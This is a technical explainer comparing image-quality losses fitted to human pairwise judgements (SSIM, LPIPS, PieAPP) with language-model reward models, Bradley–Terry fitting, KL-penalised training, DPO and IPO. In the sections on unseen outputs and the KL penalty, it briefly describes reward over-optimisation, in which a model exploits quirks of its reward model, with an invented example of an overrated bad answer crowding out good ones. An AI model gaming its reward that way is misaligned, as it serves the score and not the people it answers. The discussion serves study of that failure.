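# Fitting Image-Quality Objectives to Human Preference Judgements, Compared with Preference-Trained Reward Models

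## What an image-quality objective is and where human judgements enter

An image-quality objective is a function that scores an image's quality or error as a number, which a training procedure can then raise or lower. Engineers use these functions to train programs that compress, sharpen or generate pictures. Some are plain formulas, while others have parameters that researchers fitted to people's choices between pairs of images, much as AI companies fit a reward model (a model that scores a chatbot's answers) to people's choices between pairs of answers.

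*What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes PICO, a codec from Apple that compresses photographs. A codec is a compressor with its matching decompressor, and in PICO both are neural networks. The encoder turns a photograph into a compact array of numbers, which is stored as bits, and the decoder rebuilds a picture from them. During training, the codec processes about 120,000 images, and the training procedure keeps adjusting both networks to lower a single number, the loss. The loss has to reflect both how many bits the file takes and how bad the rebuilt picture looks. Counting bits is easy, but nobody can ask a person to judge the picture at every training step, so a formula has to estimate how bad it would look to a viewer.

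### Pixel error, PSNR and SSIM

The oldest stand-in is the mean squared error (MSE). Subtract each pixel of the rebuilt image $y$ from the same pixel of the original $x$, square the differences, and average them over all $N$ pixels:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, where higher is better: $\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}(L^2/\text{MSE})$, with $L = 255$ for ordinary 8-bit images. Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR adds no information beyond MSE when all the images have the same range. They also explain why engineers still use MSE despite decades of complaints. MSE takes little computation and has no parameters to set. It is also smooth and convex, so an optimiser can minimise it without getting stuck in a local minimum, and some problems have an exact solution.

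Structural similarity (SSIM) came out of the complaints. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the idea that human vision is tuned to the structure of a scene and cares less about its overall brightness or contrast. SSIM therefore compares small windows of the two images by their statistics. With $\mu$ for the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ for the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ for the covariance between the two windows, the usual form is

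$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ (about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images) only keep the fraction stable in flat regions. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over all positions of a sliding window. The 2004 paper shows several damaged copies of a photograph of a boat, all with an MSE of 210. SSIM is 0.92 for a copy with stretched contrast, which still looks good, and 0.71 for a blurred one.

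Both measures compare the two images position by position, which has an odd consequence. A row of eight pixels from a striped pattern that continues in both directions can illustrate this. In this example, the blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and SSIM treats the row as one window.

| Version of the row | Pixel values | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
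| Original | 0, 0, 150, 150, 0, 0, 150, 150 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 150, 0, 0, 150, 150, 0, 0, 150 | 11,250 | 7.6 dB | 0.005 |
| Blurred | 50, 50, 100, 100, 50, 50, 100, 100 | 2,500 | 14.2 dB | 0.60 |
| Flat grey | 75 throughout | 5,625 | 10.6 dB | 0.01 |

The shifted row has the same stripes as the original, but its squared error is four and a half times that of the blurred row, whose contrast has dropped to a third of the original. Even a plain grey bar has a lower error than the shifted row. SSIM ranks the rows in the same order because, after the shift, half the pixels match the original and half are inverted, so the covariance is zero.

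This row is close to a worst case, since the stripes are nearly as fine as the shift; in a smooth sky the same shift would change almost nothing. But the effect also appears in real photographs. In an example from Wang and Bovik, a portrait of Einstein has an MSE of 308 after blurring and 871 after a small sideways shift. The blurred copy also has the better SSIM score, 0.641 against 0.404. People hardly notice such shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 participants an image beside a shifted copy and asked whether the two were the same. At one pixel, 80.7% of responses were "the same", even though the participants knew that some pairs contained a shift. At two pixels the figure fell to 56%, so the tolerance is narrow.

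The underlying problem with MSE is that it ignores edges, textures, and anything else that depends on which pixels are neighbours. Wang and Bovik note that if you scramble the pixels of the original and the damaged copy in the same way, the MSE between them stays the same, although the damage may become far more visible.

### Deep-feature distance

A different approach borrows a neural network that already has some grasp of pictures. A network that has learned to name the objects in photographs turns each image into layers of internal activations. Early layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to larger shapes and parts of objects. To get a deep-feature distance, feed both images through the network and compare the activations instead of the pixels. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, wrote it as

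$$\ell = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\lVert \phi_j(y) - \phi_j(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi_j$ stands for the activations in layer $j$, and $C$, $H$ and $W$ for that layer's number of channels, height and width. So it is still a mean squared error, only in another space. The choice of layer matters a good deal. When Johnson and colleagues searched for images that minimised the distance in an early layer, they got pictures that were visually indistinguishable from the target. With later layers the content and layout survived, while colour, texture and exact shape drifted.

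These networks match human judgements of similarity surprisingly well, though nobody designed them to. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements and found that deep features matched them far better than SSIM did. This held across several network designs and training tasks, but a network with random weights did much worse. They fitted LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which puts learned weights on the activations, to the same data, and it has since become the field's default.

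Deep features reduce a metric's sensitivity to shifts but don't remove it. Ghildyal and Liu took pairs of damaged images, moved both by one pixel relative to the original, and counted how often a metric's ranking of the pair reversed. On 64-pixel images, the ranking reversed in 12.3% of cases for pixel error, 13.1% for SSIM and 6.8% for LPIPS. On 256-pixel images, all three rates were between 2.8% and 3.6%, so LPIPS had little advantage.

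### With and without an original

The measures described so far are full-reference, meaning they score an image against its original. They suit compression well because the original is always available. A no-reference measure scores an image alone. NIQE, for example, measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural scenes. An image generated from a text prompt has no original, so it needs either a no-reference score or one that checks the image against the text.

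The distinction changes what people judge. When they can see the original, the natural question is which copy is closer to it, as Zhang and colleagues asked. Without an original, people judge which image is better, and their answers depend partly on taste.

Even in compression, closeness to the original is only part of image quality. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) proves that keeping decoded images statistically similar to real ones requires either more bits or more distortion. For example, when a picture of grass is compressed to a very small file, the decoder no longer has the position of each blade. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is an average over the possibilities, which is a green smear. Convincing grass needs sharp blades, but these will mostly be in the wrong places. The paper therefore argues for adding a no-reference measure to the evaluation. *Adaptive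 Fused Prior Transfer for Controllable Generative Image Compression* (2026) does something similar, reporting pixel and structural scores alongside LPIPS, NIQE and a comparison of whole sets of images.

### The same formula as a grade and as a loss

In 2004, Wang and colleagues listed three uses for a quality metric: monitoring a system, comparing finished systems, and optimising them. Optimisation is by far the most demanding. A metric that grades finished images is applied only to the images a codec produced. When the same metric becomes the loss, an optimiser searches for any images that score well, and it will find images where the score disagrees with human judgement if such images exist and are easy to reach.

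Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, tested this by starting from random noise or a compressed copy of an image and adjusting the pixels to reduce the metric's distance to the original. If a metric is safe to optimize, this should recover the original. The score improved substantially for all 17 metrics they tried, but only some, including the multi-scale version of SSIM (MS-SSIM), recovered the original. Many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting point. Ding and colleagues attributed this to information loss. These metrics map many different images to the same internal description, so an image can match the original's description without looking like the original.

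Codecs show a milder form of the problem. *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression* (Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha, 2019) compared two neural codecs trained with MS-SSIM as the loss against two conventional formats, JPEG-2000 and BPG. Online workers saw the original with two compressed versions and chose the closer one, making 17,160 choices. On a standard set of test photographs, one of the neural codecs had the highest MS-SSIM at every file size, yet people clearly favoured BPG. This undermines the use of MS-SSIM to grade codecs trained on it, but doesn't show that it is a bad loss. These were early neural codecs, and with BPG left out, that same codec did best at small file sizes. Patel and colleagues still thought MS-SSIM a better loss than PSNR.

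The choice of loss affects how decoded images look. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance*, ran a crowdsourced study of codecs with different metrics in the loss. They found that the choice was critical and that its effects varied with image content. Current codecs tend to combine several measures. The loss in *SAMIC* (2026) is a weighted sum of bit rate, distortion and LPIPS. PICO's loss combines MSE, LPIPS and MS-SSIM with special terms for text and for seams between image tiles, and an adversarial term. For the adversarial term, a second network learns to tell decoded images from originals, and the loss falls as the two become harder to tell apart. Tatwawadi and colleagues report that this term made images much more realistic but, without the others, also added details that weren't in the originals. Combining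 several measures helped because training could no longer exploit the weaknesses of any single one.

### Where people come in

Human judgements can enter this machinery at several points, and the amount of data they have to supply differs enormously.

The simplest way to use human judgements is to set a few weights in a hand-designed formula. The classic case is MS-SSIM, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik introduced in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2003). It computes SSIM at five levels of detail. To decide how much each level should count, they made 600 distorted images, each damaged at only one level, and asked eight observers (one of them an author) to pick images from different levels that looked equally bad. Averaging the answers gave five exponents, from 0.045 for the finest detail to 0.300 for the middle level. *MSDS* (2026) similarly learns one weight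 per scale from human scores, but uses deep features. It argues for using so few parameters on the grounds that human ratings are scarce and a larger model would overfit them.

More of an objective can be fitted to human judgements while its overall form stays fixed. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) fitted the free parameters of an older model of human vision to pairwise judgements, then used the result to train image generators. LPIPS is also this kind of objective, since most of its computation comes from a network trained on other data.

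The judgements can also train an entire scoring network from scratch, though this has worked less well than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues tried it on their large dataset and report that the fitted function failed to generalise. Ding and colleagues see a general risk in this approach because an image can have millions of pixels, and human ratings cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

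People can also rank outputs of the generator being trained. They then judge the images it produces, including its particular errors, rather than an existing dataset of blurred and noisy images. Developers can fit a scoring model to these rankings, or train the generator directly on the preferred and rejected outputs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Finally, people may only check the finished product. For PICO, 610 reviewers made 74,925 blind comparisons between codecs, each with the original in view. The codecs with the best PSNR needed two to three times as many bits as PICO to look equally good to viewers. Apple's team had nonetheless used PSNR earlier to cut about 1,000 candidate network designs to 20, because it let them compare designs after only brief training. PICO also combines several of these entry points. Its loss contains LPIPS, whose weights come from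 online workers' judgements, and MS-SSIM, whose standard exponents come from those eight observers in 2003.

### The language-model counterpart

Human judgements enter language-model training mainly through rankings of the model's own outputs. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They fit a reward model, which scores answers, to these choices, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. Then they train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, typically with a KL penalty that grows as its output distribution moves away from the starting model's. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind set out this method in 2017, using people's choices between short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019, to summaries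 in 2020, and to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

A reward model is what image-quality research calls a no-reference objective, because it scores an answer to a prompt without an original to compare it with. MSE penalises a codec when its output drifts from the original photograph, while only the KL penalty keeps a chatbot near its starting point. However, a chatbot's developers can collect new judgements of its current answers, whereas the human judgements behind LPIPS date from 2018, before most of the codecs that train on it. In both fields, developers usually justify a fitted score by showing that it predicts people's choices between existing images or answers. This leaves open whether the score remains a good guide once a system is optimised against it.

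## The shared mathematics of turning comparisons into scores

A rater who compares two images says only which one they prefer, but a training procedure needs a number for each image. Image researchers and language-model developers convert comparisons into scores with the same statistics, which psychologists and chess enthusiasts worked out in the 1920s.

### Noisy scores

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always choose the same one. So the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate, and how often the choice changes shows how far apart the two specimens are in quality.

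In symbols, image A has a true quality $q_A$, and on any one occasion a viewer perceives $q_A$ plus random noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the same for every image and independent between images. The viewer picks A when A's impression exceeds B's. The difference between the two impressions is also normal, with mean $q_A - q_B$ and standard deviation $\tau\sqrt{2}$, so

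$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Inverting the formula turns an observed proportion $p$ into a distance, $q_A - q_B = \tau\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is the simplest of Thurstone's five versions, known as Case V. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, apply it to image quality and choose $\tau$ so that a 75% preference equals one unit. If 23 of 30 viewers pick A, then A lies 1.08 units above B.

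The Bradley–Terry model keeps this set-up and changes only the noise, to a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. If A has score $s_A$, the chance that its impression falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{s_A-x})$. To get the chance that A wins, multiply the density of A's impression at $x$ by the chance that B's falls below $x$, and integrate:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \int e^{s_A-x}\exp\!\big(-(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

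The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, written $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$ below.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations of this formula, including one that explains the two kinds of noise. The noise is approximately normal if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and typically Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. The choice makes little difference in practice, because the two curves are nearly the same when both are scaled so that a one-unit difference in score means a 75% preference.

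| Gap in quality | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit | 75% | 75% |
| 2 units | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| 3 units | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| 4 units | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The curves only separate in the tail, where a Bradley–Terry rater picks the worse image about three times as often.

Ernst Zermelo devised the logistic version in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, then under the model they must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. Prashnani, Cai and colleagues (2018) tested this on images in *PieAPP*, collecting 100 votes on every possible pair within each of six sets of 15 distorted images, 630 pairs in all. One score per image reproduced the measured proportions closely, although each set has 105 proportions and only 15 scores. This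 is good evidence for the model, at least for judgements of which copy is closer to an original.

### From a table of scores to a scoring network

Fitting a separate score to each item works for chess players, but it gives no score to an image that nobody has rated. A scoring network computes the score from the image or text itself, and training adjusts its weights until the scores reproduce people's choices.

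PieAPP is such a network for images. It takes a distorted image and its original and outputs an error, so lower is better and the sign in the exponent flips. For a reward model, higher is better:

$$\text{PieAPP: } P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_A-s_B}} \qquad\qquad \text{Reward model: } P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Setting $r = -s$ turns one into the other. In an example from Prashnani and colleagues, PieAPP gives two distorted copies of a photograph errors of 2.541 and 0.520. The difference is 2.021, so the predicted chance that a person picks the first copy is $1/(1+e^{2.021}) \approx 0.117$, or 11.7%. Of the people asked, 12.0% picked it.

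The two fields do tend to differ in the loss. Let $p$ be the share of raters who chose A and $\hat p$ the network's prediction. PieAPP's training minimises the squared error $(\hat p - p)^2$. Language-model developers usually minimise the cross-entropy, $-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$. When each pair has a single vote, with $y_w$ the winning answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the losing one, the cross-entropy becomes

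$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs.

Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the true proportion, but they differ in how strongly they correct a wrong prediction. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score gap is $\hat p - p$, while for squared error it is $2(\hat p-p)\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain. If everyone chose A but the network gave A a 1% chance, the cross-entropy slope would be about fifty times as steep as the squared-error slope. Cross-entropy therefore corrects confident mistakes quickly, but it also gives more influence to a pair that a careless rater got wrong.

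Image-quality networks and reward models can both be trained with either cross-entropy or squared error. *Rank-Smoothed Pairwise Learning in Perceptual Quality Assessment* (Talebi, Amid and colleagues, 2020) trained an image-quality network with cross-entropy. *Pairwise Comparisons Are All You Need* (Chahine, Ferradans and Ponce, 2024) also uses a form of cross-entropy, weighted by the number of votes for each pair.

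### The missing zero

The formulas contain only differences between scores. Adding 5 to both items' scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero is. Statisticians choose the zero point by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero or by fixing one item's score at zero.

The problem is larger for a scoring network, because each original or prompt has its own unknown constant. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, never answers to different prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that the rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+f(x)$ predict identical choices for any function $f$ of the prompt. More comparisons of this kind don't help. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) points out that no number of comparisons within two groups can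 rank an item in one against an item in the other. A reward model's scores look comparable across prompts, but the offset between prompts comes from the network's design and initial weights.

A full-reference metric can set the zero of its scale at the original image, which has no error by definition. PieAPP's scoring stage receives the difference between the features of the distorted image and those of the original. When the two images are identical, this difference is zero, so the output is the same constant for every photograph. Prashnani and colleagues subtract that constant, which gives every original a score of exactly zero. However, the raters chose only between distorted copies, so the network has to interpolate the distance from the original to the mildest distortion, which the votes don't directly measure.

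Reward models have no such anchor, because a prompt has no answer that is perfect by definition. Developers can shift the rewards to average zero, or subtract the reward of an answer that a person wrote, but both are conventions, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which answer is better.

The constant doesn't affect training in either field, because it doesn't depend on the output and so doesn't alter how a codec or chatbot should change. It matters when someone treats the scores as absolute, for instance by averaging rewards over different sets of prompts or accepting every answer above a threshold.

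### Unanimous, circular and divided choices

If all 30 viewers prefer A, the observed proportion is 1 and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. The logistic model has the same problem, because widening the gap between the two scores always makes a unanimous vote slightly more probable. Any image that never loses therefore gets an infinite score. The exact condition for finite scores dates from 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Finite scores exist, and are unique once the zero is fixed, if and only if you can follow arrows from any item to any other.

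Unanimous votes are common. In the study by Talebi and colleagues, where at least five people answered each question, 51% of questions had a 5-to-0 vote. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated 1,000 experiments with known scores and found that keeping unanimous pairs uncorrected exaggerated the distances between scores, while dropping them made the distances too small. Adding a mild prior assumption that distances are finite removed much of the bias. When each pair has only one vote, every pair is unanimous, so a network's scores stay moderate only because the same weights must fit many conflicting pairs, or because the developers stop training early or penalise large scores.

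Preferences can also form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk attribute this to images that differ in several attributes, with a different attribute deciding each comparison. Blur might decide the first, noise the second and colour the third. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If each preference in it is 60%, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

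Chahine and colleagues avoid the restriction with a network that takes two images and directly outputs the probability that one is better. They also argue that probabilities computed from scores are unreliable when quality gaps are large. But an optimiser needs a number for each image, and to get that number they still have to compare the image with others and convert the predicted choices into a scale.

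Disagreement between raters is harder to detect. Thurstone's reasoning applied to one person judging repeatedly, and he extended it to groups provided the group isn't split by prejudices for or against some feature of the specimen. Case V treats one person's wavering and lasting differences between people as the same noise. If 60% of viewers always prefer vivid colours and 40% always prefer natural ones, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4, the same as if every viewer had a faint preference for vivid colours. A system trained on that score will move towards vivid colours and displease the same 40% of viewers every time.

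Agreement rates can't distinguish independent errors from a lasting division of taste either. In a study by Rafailov and colleagues, people comparing summaries agreed with each other 65% of the time when the two systems were close and 87% when one was clearly worse. People would agree 65% of the time if each independently picked the better summary 77% of the time, but a lasting division of taste could also produce that rate.

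Thurstone's full law lets the amount of noise differ between items, which Case V does not. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) moves back towards the full law by treating a reward as a random quantity, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach. A random reward can represent uncertainty about an answer, but a single distribution still doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

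### Outputs that nobody compared

The loss covers only the pairs that people judged. Adding 100 to a reward model's score for a kind of answer that never appears in those pairs would leave the loss unchanged. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs similar scores, which is why they work on new examples, but the comparisons don't guarantee this. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so testing on them doesn't rule out wrong scores for other kinds of answers.

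An optimiser makes this worse by moving towards whatever scores highest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes over-optimisation as a model exploiting quirks of its reward model instead of pursuing the intended aim.

A full-reference metric can have some protection here if no image can score better than the original, since the optimiser then has a correct target. A squared deep-feature distance has this property because it can't fall below zero. PieAPP subtracts a constant so that the original scores zero, but this doesn't by itself rule out negative errors for other images. Even if the original is a true minimum, it may not be the only one. Ding and colleagues found this problem when metrics gave near-perfect scores to bad images.

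### Reward minus a KL penalty

Without an original to aim for, language-model developers limit how far training can move the model. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the starting model. (This "reference model" has nothing to do with a reference image.) The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

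averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is zero only when the two models are identical, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The best possible $\pi$ has an exact formula. Putting both terms under one expectation and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising

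$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the expression to be minimised equals $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

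An invented example shows what the penalty can and can't do. A model can give a dull answer, a good one, or a rare bad one that the reward model overrates.

| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 70% | 57% | 41% | 10% |
| Good | 1 | 29% | 39% | 47% | 31% |
| Bad but overrated | 3 | 1% | 4% | 12% | 59% |

The good answer becomes more common at first, but the bad one then starts to displace it. The penalty delays this failure because the bad answer starts out rare, but the penalty does not depend on which answer has the wrong reward.

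*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry model isn't a necessary choice because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough if a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under a KL penalty, however, the formula also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

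The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A codec doesn't need reinforcement learning because pixel values vary continuously. The training procedure can calculate how each pixel should change to lower the loss and pass that information back into the decoder. It can't do the same calculation for words, because they are discrete.

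### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation turns the formula for the optimum around. Write $g^*(y)$ for $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, the factor by which the optimal model makes an answer more or less probable than the starting model did. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

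$$r(x,y)=\beta\log g^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

So any reward can be written in terms of the model that would be optimal for it. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. When the expression for $r$ goes into that formula, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(\beta\log g^*(y_1)-\beta\log g^*(y_2)\big)$$

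The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and so $g^*$ with the trained model's own factor, $g_\theta$. Training then fits the model to people's choices with the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log g_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log g_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

This is the earlier reward-model loss with $\beta\log g_\theta$ replacing the reward. The derivation works because comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. DPO fixes that constant by setting $\log Z(x)$ to zero, so an implicit reward of zero means that training has not changed the answer's probability. This zero point is fixed, like PieAPP's, but it is defined by the starting model and carries no information about quality.

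Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and these changes are larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. With $\beta=0.1$, predicting a 75% preference requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its words, raising each of 200 words' probabilities by about 5.6% is enough.

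In theory, DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum. With limited data they can behave differently, because DPO in its basic form never scores newly generated answers. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it can fall even while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared. In an early test on summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time, so skipping the two-stage method didn't obviously reduce quality there. Researchers have since adapted DPO to diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

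Unanimous choices also cause a problem here. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that if people always prefer one answer, the implicit reward gap must become infinite and the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred one's must fall to zero. This happens however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer restrains the model.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) was designed to prevent this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes the problem partly to the missing reward model, which in the two-stage method acts as a brake on overfitting. IPO replaces the cross-entropy with a squared error:

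$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\log g_\theta(y_w)-\log g_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target gap is now finite. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 5, so a single vote pushes the ratio towards about 148 times its starting value, and the loss rises again if the ratio goes beyond that.

IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Its underlying objective is the probability that the model's answer is preferred to one from a fixed source, minus the KL penalty, so it still works when preferences are circular. The result depends on that source, however, so *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the choice of which answers to compare as part of the optimisation problem.

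## Rating studies: what the judgements look like and how many are needed

The formulas in the last section start from the share of people who prefer one image to another. To measure that share, researchers have to decide what to ask, which images to pair and how many people should see each pair.

### Ways of asking

Traditionally, each viewer rates an image on a scale, for instance from 0 (bad) to 10 (excellent), and the researchers average the ratings into an opinion score. Prashnani and colleagues object that people can't rate images consistently, even with the original beside them. Averaging reduces the noise, but it takes many ratings per image, so these datasets stayed small. LIVE, a standard dataset, has about 25,000 ratings of only 779 distorted images.

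Comparing two images is easier than rating one. TID2013, another standard dataset, collected about 500,000 judgements on 3,000 distorted versions of 25 photographs. It used a Swiss tournament, which pairs images with similar records and scores each image by its wins. This takes far fewer comparisons than pairing every image with every other, but an image's score then depends on which images it was compared with. Prashnani and colleagues point out that the same distorted image can get different scores in different sets.

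In forced choice with a reference, raters give no scores. A rater sees the original and two damaged copies, and must pick the copy closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues used this format for BAPPS (the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset), the data behind LPIPS. Their raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and took about three seconds per judgement. At that speed, the whole dataset amounts to roughly 400 hours of work.

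A weakness of forced choice is that raters can decide for themselves what "closer" means. Zhang and colleagues give the example of whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. To reduce this ambiguity, they ran a second test in which workers saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same or different. This question has a correct answer, which leaves less room for personal interpretation. Metrics that did well on one test also did well on the other (a correlation of 0.93).

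Online workers may click at random, so researchers mix in questions with obvious answers. In the forced-choice test, about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15 such questions right. The same-or-different test had 40 check pairs for every 160 real ones, and 32 of the 40 were identical. Workers called 70.4% of the check pairs "the same", so they must have wrongly called at least 12% of the identical pairs "different".

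Some studies also allow ties. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences through a public web app that generates images from text. It piloted three formats: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

### Many pairs or many votes

Raters for BAPPS and the PieAPP dataset answered almost the same question, but the two datasets distribute their judgements in opposite ways. BAPPS has 484,000 forced choices spread over about 188,000 pairs of patches, with two judgements per pair for training and five for testing. Zhang and colleagues used patches of only 64×64 pixels because small patches keep raters' attention on low-level detail and the space of full images is too large to cover. They distorted the training patches in more than 400 ways, including with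 96 neural networks trained for tasks such as removing noise.

Two judgements give little information about any one pair. If 80% of people prefer A, two raters will both pick A 64% of the time, split 32% of the time and both pick B 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues set the training target to 0.5 when the raters split, so the target for such a pair is 0, 0.5 or 1 rather than the true 0.8.

Prashnani and colleagues wanted the proportion itself, and worked out how many responses it would take. Let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer A, and $\tilde p$ the share among $n$ workers. They chose $n = 40$, which gives

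$$P\big(|\tilde p - p|\le 0.15\big)\ge 0.94$$

The binomial distribution confirms this. If $p = 0.5$, the expected count is 20 votes out of 40, and the tolerance allows 14 to 26, a range that has a 96% probability. If $p$ is slightly above 0.5, a count of 14 falls just outside the tolerance and the probability drops to 94%. It does not fall much lower for other values of $p$, because votes vary less when the preference is stronger.

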